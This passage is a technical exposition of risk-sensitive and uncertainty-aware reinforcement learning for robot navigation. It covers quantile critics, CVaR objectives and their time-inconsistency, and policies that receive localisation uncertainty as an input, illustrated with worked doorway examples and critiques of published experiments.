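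Dabney, Rowland and colleagues proved that, for a fixed policy, each exact update shrinks the largest gap between corresponding quantiles of any two sets of predictions to at most γ times its previous size, so repeated updates converge to a single answer. The proof does not cover a policy that improves while the critic learns, as happens in practice.

The number of quantiles also limits what the critic can represent. Each quantile sits in the middle of its share of the probability, so with five of them the lowest is the 10% quantile. At the doorway that quantile is 10, so the critic predicts no collisions. With ten, the lowest is the 5% quantile, which is −50, and the critic applies that value to a tenth of all trips. This lowers the predicted mean from 5.2 to 4, and even a risk-neutral robot would take the detour. With 32, the lowest is at about 1.6%, so the critic still misses the 1% chance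 of a collision that the robot faces when its position estimate is precise.

*Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) removed the fixed grid. Its network takes the quantile level τ as an extra input and outputs the corresponding quantile. Each training update draws new random values of τ, so the precision depends on network size and the amount of training. Rare collisions still have to occur often enough in the data for the network to learn their probability.

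A simpler critic would predict only a mean and a variance and assume that returns follow a bell curve. *Every minute counts* (2026), which trains a controller for wind farms, uses quantiles because they can also represent skewed and heavy-tailed returns. A bell curve with the doorway's mean and variance has a CVaR of −17.6 at α = 0.2, fairly close to the true −14, but at α = 0.08 its CVaR is −25, while the true value is −50.

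### Choosing actions by their CVaR

Once the critic can output any quantile, estimating CVaR takes one line of code, which draws τ uniformly between 0 and α instead of between 0 and 1 and averages the critic's outputs. At the doorway with α = 0.2, the critic outputs −50 for the two fifths of draws that fall below 0.08 and 10 for the rest, so the average tends to −14. Other distortion risk measures need only a different way of drawing τ.

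The average is noisy if the program takes few draws. Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues used 32 per decision. For example, suppose a doorway has a collision probability of 0.01 and a CVaR at 0.2 of 7, while a detour is worth 5. On average, one draw in twenty lands on the collision, but three or more of the 32 draws do so about 21% of the time, which pulls the average below 5. Even with a perfect critic, the robot would therefore take the wrong route on about a fifth of its trips. Using evenly spaced values of τ instead of random ones avoids this problem.

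The same researchers tried CVaR at α = 0.1 on six Atari games and evaluated the policy by its mean score. It did much better than the risk-neutral policy in two games and somewhat worse in two others. They could not say why risk aversion raised the mean, but suggested that it may help a player stay alive longer, which often brings more reward.

Comparing actions one by one works for a joystick with a few positions. The waypoint-following robot that Choi and colleagues trained chooses its speed and rate of turn from continuous ranges, so the program cannot score every option. Ma, Chen and colleagues dealt with this in *DSAC* (2020), short for distributional soft actor-critic. The word "soft" refers to a bonus for randomness in the policy, which keeps the robot exploring. As Choi and colleagues describe the algorithm, it repeats four steps:

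1. The robot drives, and the program stores each situation, action, reward and next situation.
2. For a stored transition, the actor proposes an action in the next situation, and a delayed copy of the critic predicts quantiles of the return from there.
3. The program adds the stored reward to these discounted quantiles and adjusts the critic towards them with the quantile loss.
4. The actor proposes an action in the stored situation, and the program computes its CVaR from the critic's quantiles. It then calculates how the CVaR would change if the robot drove slightly slower or turned slightly more, and adjusts the actor in the direction that raises it.

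In step 4 the actor maximises

E[ (1/K) Σ_k Z_{ατ_k}(s, a) − η log π(a|s) ]

where each of the K values τ_k is a uniform draw between 0 and 1, Z_{ατ_k} is the critic's quantile at level ατ_k, π(a|s) is the policy's probability density for the action, and η sets the size of the randomness bonus. The risk level appears only in this step. With α = 1 the method is risk-neutral, and an engineer can make it risk-averse by changing one number. (Choi and colleagues also feed the risk level to both networks so that it can change while the robot drives.) The critic's predicted return includes the bonuses for randomness at later steps, so the score is not exactly the CVaR of the reward, and the difference grows with η.

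### Learning from the worst episodes

*Policy-gradient* methods can do without a critic. They run a batch of complete episodes and then make the actions from good episodes more likely and those from bad episodes less likely. Tamar and colleagues adapted this to CVaR in 2015. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, give the resulting estimate, which for a batch of N episodes is

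(1/(αN)) Σ (G_i − q) Σ_t ∇ log π(a_{i,t} | s_{i,t}), summed over episodes with G_i ≤ q.

Here G_i is the return of episode i, q is the α-quantile of the batch's returns, and ∇ log π is the change to the network's weights that would make the action more likely. Since G_i − q is never positive, the update only makes actions less likely, with the strongest effect on those in the episodes with the lowest returns.

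This method optimizes the CVaR of the whole return directly, but it discards a fraction 1 − α of the data. With 400 episodes per batch and α = 0.05, it learns from only 20 episodes. Greenberg and colleagues estimate that this reduces sample efficiency by a factor of 1/α, which is 20 here.

The discarded episodes may also be the ones that show the better behavior. In the doorway example with α = 0.05, a robot that starts out using the doorway on every trip collides on 8% of them, so the worst 5% all return −50. The quantile q is then also −50, G_i − q is zero for every episode in the sum, and the gradient vanishes. Always taking the detour would raise CVaR from −50 to 5, but if the robot tries it only occasionally, those trips return 5 and the algorithm discards them. Collisions continue to fill the worst 5% until the robot takes the detour on more than 37.5% of its trips, and the update does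 not move it in that direction.

Greenberg and colleagues call this *blindness to success*. They proved that when a share β of episodes has the same lowest return and β is greater than α, the probability of escaping within n training steps is at most n·exp(−2N(β − α)²), where N is the batch size. For β = 0.25, α = 0.05 and batches of 400, this bound is below one in ten million over a million steps. Larger batches make escape even less likely because lucky samples become rarer. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) notes that researchers often overlook the vanishing gradient because they assume continuous rewards, under which exact ties don't occur.

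Their demonstration uses a maze with a short route and a long one. The agent earns 16 points for reaching the target and loses one point per step, up to 32. In 20% of episodes, a guard on the short route deducts a random number of points, averaging 32. The short route has the higher mean return, but the long route has the higher CVaR at α = 0.05. With the standard CVaR gradient, the agent took the long route in up to half of the episodes during training, but none of those episodes were among the worst 5%. In most training steps, the worst 5% consisted entirely of episodes in which the agent wandered until it had lost all 32 points, so the algorithm had nothing to learn from.

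The remedy has two parts. The first is a schedule in which the risk level starts at 1, where every episode counts, and falls to the target over the first 80% of training. The schedule alone led the agent to the short route, because early training was nearly risk-neutral. Greenberg and colleagues therefore added a sampler that makes difficult conditions more common, here by raising the guard's frequency and fee, and gave the extra episodes less weight to correct for this. The sampler alone also failed because the agent still overlooked the long route, which it found only when the two parts were combined.

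Greenberg and colleagues also trained a simulated car to follow an erratic leader, which had a 0.2% chance of braking hard each time it chose a manoeuvre. At α = 0.01, the combined method reduced the CVaR of the cost by 28% compared with the baselines. The standard CVaR gradient did worse than risk-neutral training even on CVaR, so switching to a risk-averse objective without changing anything else can produce a less safe policy. The sampler requires some control over training conditions, which is usually possible in a simulator but not in a real corridor. They found similar limitations in distributional critics, but their remedy works only with policy gradients.

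### When new information reverses the plan

Suppose the robot finds out at the fork whether its position estimate is sharp or poor, and can choose its route accordingly. It now has a third plan, to take the doorway only when the estimate is sharp. Collisions then occur on 0.5% of all trips, and the half of trips with a poor estimate return 5. Before the robot knows which case it is in, the CVaR of this plan at α = 0.2 is

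(0.005 × (−50) + 0.195 × 5) / 0.2 = 3.625.

Always taking the detour scores 5, so it is the better plan. The robot then reaches the fork, and the estimate turns out to be sharp. The doorway's collision probability is now 0.01, so its CVaR is 10 − 60 × 0.01/0.2 = 7, compared with 5 for the detour. The robot should now take the doorway, according to the same measure at the same level.

The order changes even though the robot had already allowed for everything it has learned. This happens because the worst fifth now consists of different trips. Before the fork, half of all trips return 5, so the successes at the doorway, which return 10, never enter the worst fifth. A sharp estimate rules out the trips with a poor one, and successes then make up 19 of the worst 20 percentage points. An objective that can reverse its ranking like this is *time-inconsistent*. The mean never does so, which is why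 a risk-neutral critic can work backwards from the end of a run one step at a time.

There are two standard ways to define the objective over a whole run. *Static* risk applies the risk measure once, at the start, to the whole return, and the robot must keep to the plan that scores best then. In this example, the robot would take the detour even with a sharp estimate. *Nested* risk applies the measure at every step to the score of the rest of the run. At the fork, the best choice is worth 7 with a sharp estimate and 5 with a poor one. One step earlier, these two values are equally likely, so the worst fifth of outcomes are all worth 5, which makes the nested score 5.

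| Plan at α = 0.2 | Static score at the start | Nested score at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Always the doorway | −14 | −35 |
| Doorway only when sharp | 3.625 | 5 |
| Always the detour | 5 | 5 |

A robot that follows the nested measure takes the doorway when its estimate is sharp and never has reason to change its plan partway. But the nested score is hard to interpret, because it is not the average of any fraction of trips. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) also describes nested policies as often too conservative. The first row of the table fits this, since −35 comes from taking the worst fifth of trips within the worse of the two cases. The second row shows the opposite, so nested risk is not always more cautious.

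At each step, the distributional actor-critic described above picks the action whose remaining return has the highest CVaR, given how the robot will behave later. Muni and colleagues report that Lim and Malik showed in 2022 that policies learned this way are optimal for neither static nor nested risk. For example, suppose there is a turning before the fork that gives a certain return of 4. The critic has learned that the robot will take the doorway at the fork whenever its estimate is sharp, so driving on scores 3.625. The robot therefore takes the turning, although it could have driven on and taken the detour for a certain 5, which is better under both static and nested risk.

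The method can still be useful. If most of a run's risk lies in the next few seconds, as it often does when a robot drives among obstacles, little information arrives between a decision and its outcome, and the objectives may lead to mostly the same choices. But a robot trained this way with α = 0.2 does not necessarily maximise the average return over the worst fifth of its runs, so an engineer who needs that average has to measure it.

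### Keeping a running total

To maximise static CVaR, the robot has to keep track of the rewards it has received, and Bäuerle and Ott showed in 2011 that a running total is enough. The robot starts with a threshold w and subtracts each reward as it arrives, and the policy receives the remainder as an input. For each w, training finds the policy that minimises the expected amount by which the total reward falls below w. An outer search then picks the w that gives the highest CVaR.

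At the doorway, the best threshold for α = 0.2 is 5. If the estimate turns out to be sharp, the detour meets this threshold exactly, while the doorway has a 1% chance of missing it by 55, so it misses by 0.55 on average. The robot therefore stays with the detour and no longer reverses its plan.

The remainder matters even more when earlier rewards vary. Suppose that on one trip in ten somebody blocks the robot's way before the fork, and the delay lowers its return by 4. If the robot always takes the detour, its return is 1 on those trips and 5 on the others, for a CVaR of 3. If it takes the doorway whenever the estimate is sharp, the CVaR is about 2.6. A policy without the running total can do no better than 3. With the running total, the policy can take into account that a delayed robot still needs 9 at the fork. The detour would certainly leave that robot 4 short, while the doorway with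 a sharp estimate has an expected shortfall of only 0.59. The best plan is to take the doorway only when the robot has been delayed and the estimate is sharp, which gives a CVaR of about 3.85.

Under the CVaR objective, the robot takes the riskier route when it is running late, because a delayed trip is already among the worst and there is more to gain by taking the risk. Engineers who don't want a robot to hurry through narrow gaps to make up for lost time could apply CVaR to collision costs alone.

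With discounting, if t is the amount still needed and r the reward, the next value is

t′ = (t − r)/γ.

Dividing by γ restates the amount in the units of the next step. In Bäuerle and Ott's version, the agent receives all its feedback as a single shortfall at the end, which makes learning slow. Muni and colleagues also proved that if the critic's values are bounded, the only solution of the older equation for endless runs is zero everywhere, so the values don't indicate which action is best.

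Their alternative pays the robot at each step for the change in its shortfall:

step reward = max(t, 0) − max(t − r, 0).

Without discounting, the delayed robot starts with t = 5, receives −4 for the delay and then needs 9 more to reach the threshold. Getting through the doorway gives a reward of 9 rather than 10, because the last point lies above the threshold. The detour gives 5. These rewards add up to the starting shortfall minus the final one, so they don't change the best policy for a given threshold. Muni and colleagues proved that the resulting update has only one solution among bounded functions and converges to it.

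The threshold is a continuous number, and their algorithms round it to a grid. If the grid spacing is Δ, the CVaR they achieve is within γΔ/((1 − γ)α) of the best possible. This guarantee is weak for long runs. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.2, the bound is 495 times the spacing, so a spacing of 0.01 guarantees only that the error is at most about 5, which is the entire value of the detour. In their experiments, the gap narrowed steadily as the grid became finer.

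In the test, a simulated robot crossed a grid of terrain, with a penalty of 1 for each move and 10 for entering a crater. It sometimes moved in an unintended direction. One training run with 5,000 threshold values produced policies for every risk level α from 0.01 to 1, because changing α only changes the starting threshold. The learning version needed less experience than would be expected from its larger table, because the program can work out from a single real step what would have followed for every threshold. It converged after about 50,000 iterations. As α fell, the robot entered fewer craters, and between 0.6 and 0.5 it switched from a short corridor to a longer, safer route. For small α, its policy had a higher CVaR than the risk-neutral policy.

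These algorithms store a separate value for each grid cell, threshold and action, which is impossible for a robot with a laser scanner. A neural network can instead take the remaining amount as one more input. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) does this with a budget for safety costs. Its policy for the TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, has 26 inputs, including the budget. Many researchers leave the running total out of the policy's inputs. According to *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, such policies are simpler, and earlier work found that they perform well in practice. How much CVaR they lose depends on how much the rewards vary before the important decisions.

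### Tracking the risk level instead

Chow and colleagues, whose 2015 paper connected CVaR with errors in the robot's model, proposed using the current risk level as the extra input. At risk level α, the adversary can multiply probabilities by up to 1/α. If it multiplies the probability of the next state by ξ, the risk level becomes αξ, and the robot solves the rest of the problem at that level. This looks more convenient than a running total, because risk levels always lie between 0 and 1 and the robot doesn't have to search for a threshold.

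*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) showed that this method can fail to find the best policy, however finely one divides the risk levels. The method correctly evaluates a fixed policy, but it can go wrong when it also chooses the policy, because at each step it picks the best action for a risk level that the adversary has already set. In the real problem, the robot commits to a policy and the adversary responds to it. Earlier work had assumed that the problem has a saddle point, in which case the order makes no difference, but Hau and colleagues showed that it may not have one.

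A variation on the doorway shows the gap. Suppose that whenever the estimate is poor, a member of staff guides the robot to the room for a certain return of 7, and that with a sharp estimate it still has its usual two routes. The adversary's best move in Chow and colleagues' method is to lower the probability of a sharp estimate from 0.5 to 0.3. The factor is 0.6, so the risk level there becomes 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, at which the doorway and the detour both score exactly 5. The method therefore values the whole problem at

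0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 7 = 6.4.

No policy achieves that. The true CVaR is 5.575 for taking the doorway when the estimate is sharp and 5 for taking the detour. The method also computes the same value for both routes, so it may choose the worse one. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) likewise finds that the approach does not recover the optimal policy. Chow and colleagues' result about model errors still holds because it applies to each fixed policy. Hau and colleagues also proved that a similar decomposition works for value at risk.

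### A quantile critic on a reach-avoid task

*Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control via Risk-Sensitive Action-Value Iteration and Quantile Regression* (Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues, 2025) applied CVaR to a simulated wheeled robot that had to reach as many goals as possible in 1,000 steps. Ten obstacles and ten restricted areas, placed at random in each episode, imposed safety costs. The critic predicted 32 quantiles of the cost of reaching goals. The paper added a penalty to the critic's quantile loss for the gap between a set limit and the CVaR of the safety costs in recent experience, calculated over the worst 10% or 5%.

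| Training loss | Goals reached in 100 test episodes | Average safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile loss only | 239 | 0.05 |
| With a penalty on the mean safety cost | 329 | 0.06 |
| With a penalty on CVaR, either level | 448 | 0.05 |

The robot trained with the CVaR penalty reached 87% more goals than the one trained without a penalty, at the same average safety cost. This is a gain in performance more than in safety, and the average cost is a poor measure of rare, serious violations.

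It is also unclear whether CVaR produced the gain. In the published formulas, the penalty depends only on already recorded safety costs, which don't change with the critic's weights. The penalty should therefore have no gradient and no direct effect on what the critic learns, unless the code connects the penalty to the weights in a way the formulas omit. The two risk levels gave identical results in every column, as one would expect if the penalty had no effect. Enwerem and colleagues list random seeds only for testing, so some of the difference between methods may be due to luck in training.

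They also prove that their risk-sensitive update converges to a unique cost distribution. The proof assumes that the distribution of safety costs is a function of the distribution of total costs and changes no faster than the total-cost distribution does. In this task a restricted area can lie on or off the shortest path to the goal, so two routes with the same total cost can have very different safety costs. The proof also concerns an update that passes the CVaR of the safety costs back from one step to the next, but their listed algorithm passes back the critic's mean prediction.

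## Giving the policy a measure of uncertainty as an input

The doorway's 8% collision rate is the average of 1% when the position estimate is sharp and 15% when it is poor. The doorway's expected return is 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−50) = 9.4 with a sharp estimate and 0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × (−50) = 1.0 with a poor one. The detour's expected return is 5, so a risk-neutral robot whose policy receives the quality of the estimate takes the doorway when the estimate is sharp and the detour when it is poor. Its expected return rises from 5.2 to 7.2, and it collides on 0.5% of trips instead of 8%.

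An *uncertainty-conditioned* policy takes a measure of uncertainty as one of its inputs. In the doorway example, a single yes-or-no signal is enough, but a real robot has to summarise its uncertainty about thousands of possible positions in a form that a network can use. A badly chosen summary can leave out information the policy needs.

### The belief as the ideal input

In theory, the ideal input is the robot's whole belief. Åström (1965), in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*, studied this kind of control problem, and Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought the theory from operations research into artificial intelligence. In their controller, a state estimator updates the belief after each action and observation, and the policy chooses an action based only on the belief.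 A correctly computed belief is a *sufficient statistic*, meaning that no further detail about the past would improve the robot's predictions or raise its expected return.

One example uses a row of four cells, in which the third is the goal and the other three look identical. A robot starts in one of those three, each equally likely, and tries to move east, but each move goes the wrong way with probability 0.1. If it does not reach the goal, the belief is 0.45 for the second cell, 0.45 for the fourth and 0.10 for the first. After another eastward move without success, the belief for the fourth cell rises to 0.74. The robot should now turn back, but a policy that used only the latest observation could not make that change, because the observation has been the same throughout.

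The theory also explains why a robot can learn to gather information without a special reward for it. Under a belief b, the expected reward of an action a is its average reward over the possible states, weighted by their probabilities, Σ b(s) R(s, a). Looking for a landmark may bring no immediate reward, but it lets the robot choose later actions that better suit its true position. *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* (1973) showed that, with a fixed number of steps left, the best expected return is a piecewise linear, convex function of the state probabilities.

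The doorway gives a small example of such a function. Suppose the robot can't read off the quality of its estimate and gives probability b to its being poor. The doorway is then worth 9.4 − 8.4b and the detour 5, so the best choice is worth

max(9.4 − 8.4b, 5).

This value falls linearly as b rises to about 0.52, then stays constant. At b = 0.5 it is 5.2. If the robot then learns the quality for certain, b becomes 0 or 1 with equal probability. The value is 9.4 at b = 0 and 5 at b = 1, which averages to 7.2, so the information is worth 2 points.

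An imperfect check gives part of the gain. If it raises an alarm for 80% of poor estimates and 20% of sharp ones, b is 0.8 after an alarm and 0.2 otherwise, and the expected return is 6.36. If the check is so weak that b stays below 0.52 even after an alarm, the robot always takes the doorway, so the check does not increase the expected return.

### When a mean and a spread are enough

The usual summary of a robot's belief about its position and heading is a mean and a covariance matrix, which together contain nine distinct numbers. If the belief is Gaussian, these numbers describe it completely. In *Finding Approximate POMDP Solutions Through Belief Compression*, Roy, Gordon and Thrun (2011) studied navigation in a Pittsburgh retirement home and observed that a robot's belief typically has a single peak and covers a small area. A mean and covariance summarize such beliefs well.

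The mean and standard deviation do not adequately describe a belief with two separate peaks. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot in an office building that is almost certainly in the northeast corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor. Similarly, if a robot is equally likely to be at 0 metres or 10 metres along a corridor, the mean is 5 metres, where the robot certainly is not, and the standard deviation is also 5 metres. A belief with a single broad peak at 5 metres can have the same mean and standard deviation. But with two peaks, seeing one distinctive door may be enough to locate the robot, while with one broad peak the robot still has to measure its distance from something.

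Entropy, a single number for how spread out a distribution is, discards even more information. Two equally likely cells give an entropy of one bit whether they are adjacent or in different corridors. Roy and colleagues simulated a building with two ring-shaped corridors and tested a planner that tried to reach the goal with the lowest possible entropy. It did very poorly over 10,000 trials because it could not distinguish uncertainty about which corridor the robot was in from uncertainty about its position along the corridor, although the robot needed to check its corridor only in the first case.

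To learn a better summary, they collected 500 beliefs from a hand-written controller and fitted a curved surface close to all of them. Five or six coordinates on the surface could roughly reconstruct any belief, so they planned using only those coordinates. In one simulated test, the robot did not know which of two places in a corridor it had started from. It drove past the goal to a laboratory door, where it could work out which way it was facing, and then came back. A controller that used only the most likely position signalled arrival in the wrong place about half the time.

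How the coordinates were fitted also mattered. Principal components analysis, the standard method, fits a flat surface. With five coordinates, it stopped the false arrivals, but the robot did not recognise the goal when it got there. In a harder task, where the robot had to find a person wandering through a building, six coordinates on the curved surface described the person's possible locations better than 40 on a flat one. The search policy based on the flat surface was about six times worse than the best policy based on the curved one.

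### Choosing a measure and connecting it to the network

The simplest design appends one number to the observation, so only the network's input layer has to change. In *Massive Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning for Active SLAM* (Arce Llobera, Placed and colleagues, 2026), a wheeled robot's policy receives 130 numbers: 128 laser ranges, the heading, and an uncertainty value calculated from the covariance of the robot's estimated position and heading.

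A single number can't show the direction in which the robot's position is most uncertain. Suppose the position error has a standard deviation of 5 centimetres sideways and 50 centimetres along the robot's path. The robot can probably get through the doorway. If the two figures were swapped, it probably couldn't, but the covariance matrix would have the same determinant, trace and largest eigenvalue, which are the usual ways to reduce it to one number. The separate entries of the matrix, measured relative to the door frame, would distinguish the two cases.

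The policy can also receive a quantity computed from the belief that bears more directly on the decision, such as the probability of a collision. *When to Localize?* (Shek, Torshizi and colleagues, 2024) uses a *particle filter*, which represents the belief as a set of sample positions, 100 in this case. The filter moves every sample as the robot moves, and the share of samples that hit an obstacle is the predicted collision probability. The policy receives this probability and the estimated distance to the goal. The probability may be higher for a narrow belief beside a rock than for a wide belief in open water, so the policy doesn't have to learn the geometry. Shek and colleagues also left map coordinates out of the input so that the policy would work on new maps, but the filter still needs a map of the obstacles and a model of the robot's motion.

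*Learning Resilient Behaviors for Navigation Under Uncertainty* (Fan, Long and colleagues, 2019) instead measures uncertainty about the surroundings. Its policy receives one predicted variance for each laser beam. Convolutional layers process these variances along with the scan, combining neighbouring readings. The policy can therefore keep away from the side that is hard to predict, which it could not identify from an average over all beams.

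All of these inputs describe how uncertain the robot or its surroundings are. *GUIDEd Agents* (Puthumanaillam, Padrao and colleagues, 2024) adds a map of how much uncertainty the task can tolerate in each place. A two-metre error may be harmless in the middle of a lake but cause a collision beside a fountain. The policy receives the map's value at the robot's estimated position along with the robot's current uncertainty.

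A recurrent network can also form its own estimate of uncertainty in its memory, for example by tracking the time since the robot last passed a landmark. This requires no filter and no assumption about the shape of the belief. However, the network has to learn from the reward what to remember, and an engineer cannot easily read the uncertainty from its memory. Shek et al. and Arce Llobera et al. combine the two approaches by feeding an explicit measure of uncertainty into a recurrent policy.

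In an actor-critic method, the critic also needs the measure of uncertainty as an input. In the doorway example, a critic that does not receive the quality of the position estimate predicts 5.2 whether the estimate is good or poor. The actor then gets the same feedback in both cases, so training gives it no signal to act differently, even though its own input distinguishes them.

### Why uncertainty has to vary during training

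A network learns to use an input only if that input varies during training. Suppose an engineer trains the doorway robot in a simulator that always supplies a precise estimate. The robot learns to take the doorway, which is right when the collision probability is 0.01. Because the uncertainty input is constant, the weights on it act as a fixed offset, and training doesn't teach the network how to respond to larger values. When the real robot has a poor estimate, the uncertainty input falls outside the training data, and the robot may well take the doorway even though the collision probability is now 0.15.

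The variation also has to match the real errors. If the simulator labelled estimates as sharp or poor at random, taking the doorway would return 5.2 on average under either label, and the best policy would ignore the labels.

Changing the filter after training can cause a related problem, because two filters may output different uncertainty values for the same error. If the new filter's values are all much higher, the doorway robot treats every estimate as poor, always takes the detour and gets a reward of 5. If they are all much lower, it always takes the doorway and its collision rate returns to 8%.

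Arce Llobera and colleagues handle such a change by continuing to train the policy while they mix the two signals:

U = αU_new + (1 − α)U_old.

Here α is a mixing weight, not a risk level. It rises steadily from 0 to 1 so that the policy adapts gradually to the new input values. They used this gradual increase to move their policy to a different mapping system, but did not compare it with an abrupt switch.

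### A boat that can buy a position fix

An uncertainty input is especially useful when the robot can act to reduce its uncertainty. Suppose the doorway robot can take a position fix, which always gives it a sharp estimate but subtracts 2 points from its return. Without a measure of its uncertainty, the best it can do is take a fix on every trip, for an expected return of 9.4 − 2 = 7.4. With the measure, it takes a fix only when its estimate is poor, and its expected return rises to 0.5 × 9.4 + 0.5 × 7.4 = 8.4.

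Puthumanaillam and colleagues studied this kind of choice with a real boat on a lake. In their scenario, the boat is on a covert mission, and every GPS fix increases the risk of detection. By default, the boat makes a noisy estimate of its position from motion sensors and a water-quality probe. Each action sets the propulsion, the steering angle and the source of the position estimate. Using the noisy estimate lowers the reward slightly, and using GPS lowers it more.

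Their method, GUIDE, starts from a written instruction such as "visit dock while avoiding top-right quadrant". A parser splits the instruction into objectives and constraints. CLIP, a network that measures how well a text matches an image, then compares each of them with patches of an overhead picture of the lake. The value of the map at location l is

U(l) = 0.5 Φ(l) + 0.3 C(l) + 0.2 E(l)

where Φ is the location's relevance to the objectives, C its relevance to the constraints, and E a score for factors such as water depth and known obstacles. Puthumanaillam and colleagues used 2,500 annotated overhead images to adapt CLIP to this purpose.

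Puthumanaillam, Padrao and colleagues call U the acceptable level of uncertainty, but their formula makes it largest where the location matters most to the task, which is where uncertainty should be lowest. Their extended abstract, *Enhancing Robot Navigation Policies with Task-Specific Uncertainty Managements* (2025), also describes U as showing how critical low uncertainty is. A network can learn either convention, so the mismatch probably doesn't affect the results, but it would mislead anybody who read the map as a tolerance in metres.

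The policy receives the *augmented state*

s̃ = [s, U(s), u(s)]

where s is the ordinary observation, U(s) is the map's value at the boat's position and u(s) is the boat's current uncertainty about that position. Soft actor-critic, the non-distributional relative of the method that Choi and colleagues used, trains the actor and the critics on this state. The objective is expected return plus the usual bonus for randomness, so GUIDE is risk-neutral. It has no separate penalty for being uncertain. The boat learns to buy a fix when the likely gain on the task exceeds the price.

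Puthumanaillam and colleagues ran 50 trials for each of seven task types and measured the share of the task that the boat completed. The boat reached a goal if it came within 1.5 metres of it. On perimeter tasks, it had to stay within a 3.5-metre corridor around the path. It also had to keep at least 3 metres away from anything it was told to avoid. The plain baseline in the table is soft actor-critic without the two extra inputs. The penalised baseline also loses reward in proportion to its uncertainty.

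| Task type | Plain | Penalised | "CVaR" | GUIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a coordinate | 67.2% | 82.1% | 68.8% | 95.7% |
| Reach a landmark | 68.9% | 84.3% | 66.8% | 91.5% |
| Avoid an object | 71.3% | 83.2% | 78.4% | 87.4% |
| Follow a perimeter | 44.3% | 51.6% | 41.6% | 85.6% |
| Explore an area | 88.6% | 92.4% | 84.9% | 97.3% |
| Reach a goal outside a restricted area | 70.8% | 82.1% | 71.2% | 88.6% |
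| Several goals in one run | 31.3% | 42.9% | 30.9% | 81.7% |

GUIDE did best on all seven task types. Its lead over the penalised baseline was only 4 to 7 percentage points on four of them, but 34 points on perimeter tasks and 39 on runs with several goals. In the recorded tracks, the plain policy often took position fixes in open water and went without them near the fountains, where it collided. GUIDE took them near obstacles and along perimeters.

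The learning algorithm also made a difference. With the same inputs, a policy trained with PPO completed 81.7% of landmark tasks, slightly less than the penalised baseline, but it beat that baseline on the other six task types. In the 2025 abstract, separate text and location networks replace CLIP in making the map, and completion rates on the four task types covered are within two points of those above. The gain therefore doesn't seem to depend on a particular map generator.

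It is harder to tell which input produced the gain, because the plain baseline receives only s and so lacks both the map value and the boat's uncertainty. The map value alone could account for much of the improvement, since a boat that received it could learn to switch to GPS near fountains without any measure of its own uncertainty. A similar hand-written rule in the study, which switched to GPS within 3.5 metres of an obstacle or an important area, completed only 49.6% of perimeter tasks and 42.1% of runs with several goals. That suggests location alone is not enough, but a learned policy might use the map better than a fixed rule does. Two more baselines, one with U(s) alone and one with u(s) alone, would show how much each input contributes.

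The penalised baseline has a similar limitation. It loses reward for being uncertain but doesn't receive u as an input, so it cannot learn to get a fix only when u is high. Its results therefore don't show how well a penalty works for a policy that also receives u.

The low scores in the "CVaR" column are even weaker evidence of how a risk-averse objective such as CVaR would perform with the same inputs as GUIDE. Puthumanaillam and colleagues describe this baseline as optimising the worst 5% of outcomes, but the algorithm they cite for it, by Kahn and colleagues in 2017, does not use CVaR. Fan and colleagues describe that algorithm as a model-based controller that minimises a risk term built from predicted collision probability and uncertainty. Whatever the baseline optimised, it too received only s.

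### Deciding when to localise

An underwater vehicle faces the same kind of choice as the boat. Its position estimate drifts while it is submerged, and surfacing for a GPS fix takes time and may put it in the path of a ship. *When to Localize?* (Williams, Torshizi and Tokekar, 2024) used a planner that simulates many possible futures from the current belief before each action. The planner minimised the number of fixes while keeping the share of simulated positions that fail below 10%. In one simulated tunnel with shipping lanes overhead, the vehicle surfaced mostly before the first lane and after the last. On that crossing, which took 12 or more moves without a fix, the planner exceeded the 10% limit on average.

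The planner was also slow, taking about 20 seconds to choose one action. Shek and colleagues, including all three researchers from the earlier work, replaced it with a learned policy, RiskRL, that takes at most 20 milliseconds. RiskRL receives the predicted collision probability and distance described above and decides only whether to move or localise. A separate program steers the robot.

Each fix costs one point of reward, and the probability of failure must not exceed 0.4. The training algorithm enforces this limit by adding a term to the reward:

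adjusted reward = r + λ(1[no failure] − k)

where r is the ordinary reward, 1[no failure] is 1 as long as the robot has not failed and 0 otherwise, and k is a constant that depends on the limit. The algorithm raises λ when the robot fails too often, which makes failure more expensive relative to a fix. When the robot is safer than it needs to be, λ falls and the robot economises on fixes.

Shek and colleagues trained the policy on one small grid map and tested it on two larger, harder ones, based on the Chesapeake and on St Thomas in the Virgin Islands. The robot drifted to one side on 20% of its moves. RiskRL reached the goal in 57% of runs on the Chesapeake map and 61% on the St Thomas map, compared with 31% and 29% for the next-best method on each. It took only slightly more fixes than a fixed schedule of one every three moves. On the training map, fixed schedules had done about as well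 as RiskRL.

A success rate of 57% means that 43 of the 100 runs failed, just over the 40% allowed. The difference could easily be chance. Still, a real vehicle would need a far stricter limit, and these tests do not show whether the method could meet one.

The main learned baseline received the same two numbers as RiskRL, so the study does not measure what the uncertainty input contributes. The baseline had a fixed penalty for failure instead of a limit, and it took only 4.8 fixes per run on the Chesapeake map and 2.6 on the St Thomas map. It tended to localise near obstacles and turns, where the predicted collision probability was already high, while RiskRL spread its fixes more evenly along the path. The two policies also differed in network size, discount factor and training time, so the limit may not explain the whole gap. Still, the baseline shows that a policy can learn to make poor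 use of a useful measure of uncertainty.

### Mapping while keeping track of position

A robot exploring an unknown building has no map to locate itself on, so it has to build one as it goes. This is called *simultaneous localisation and mapping* (SLAM). In *active SLAM*, the robot also chooses its route to keep both the map and its position estimate accurate. Going back to a familiar place reduces uncertainty but takes time that the robot could spend exploring new areas.

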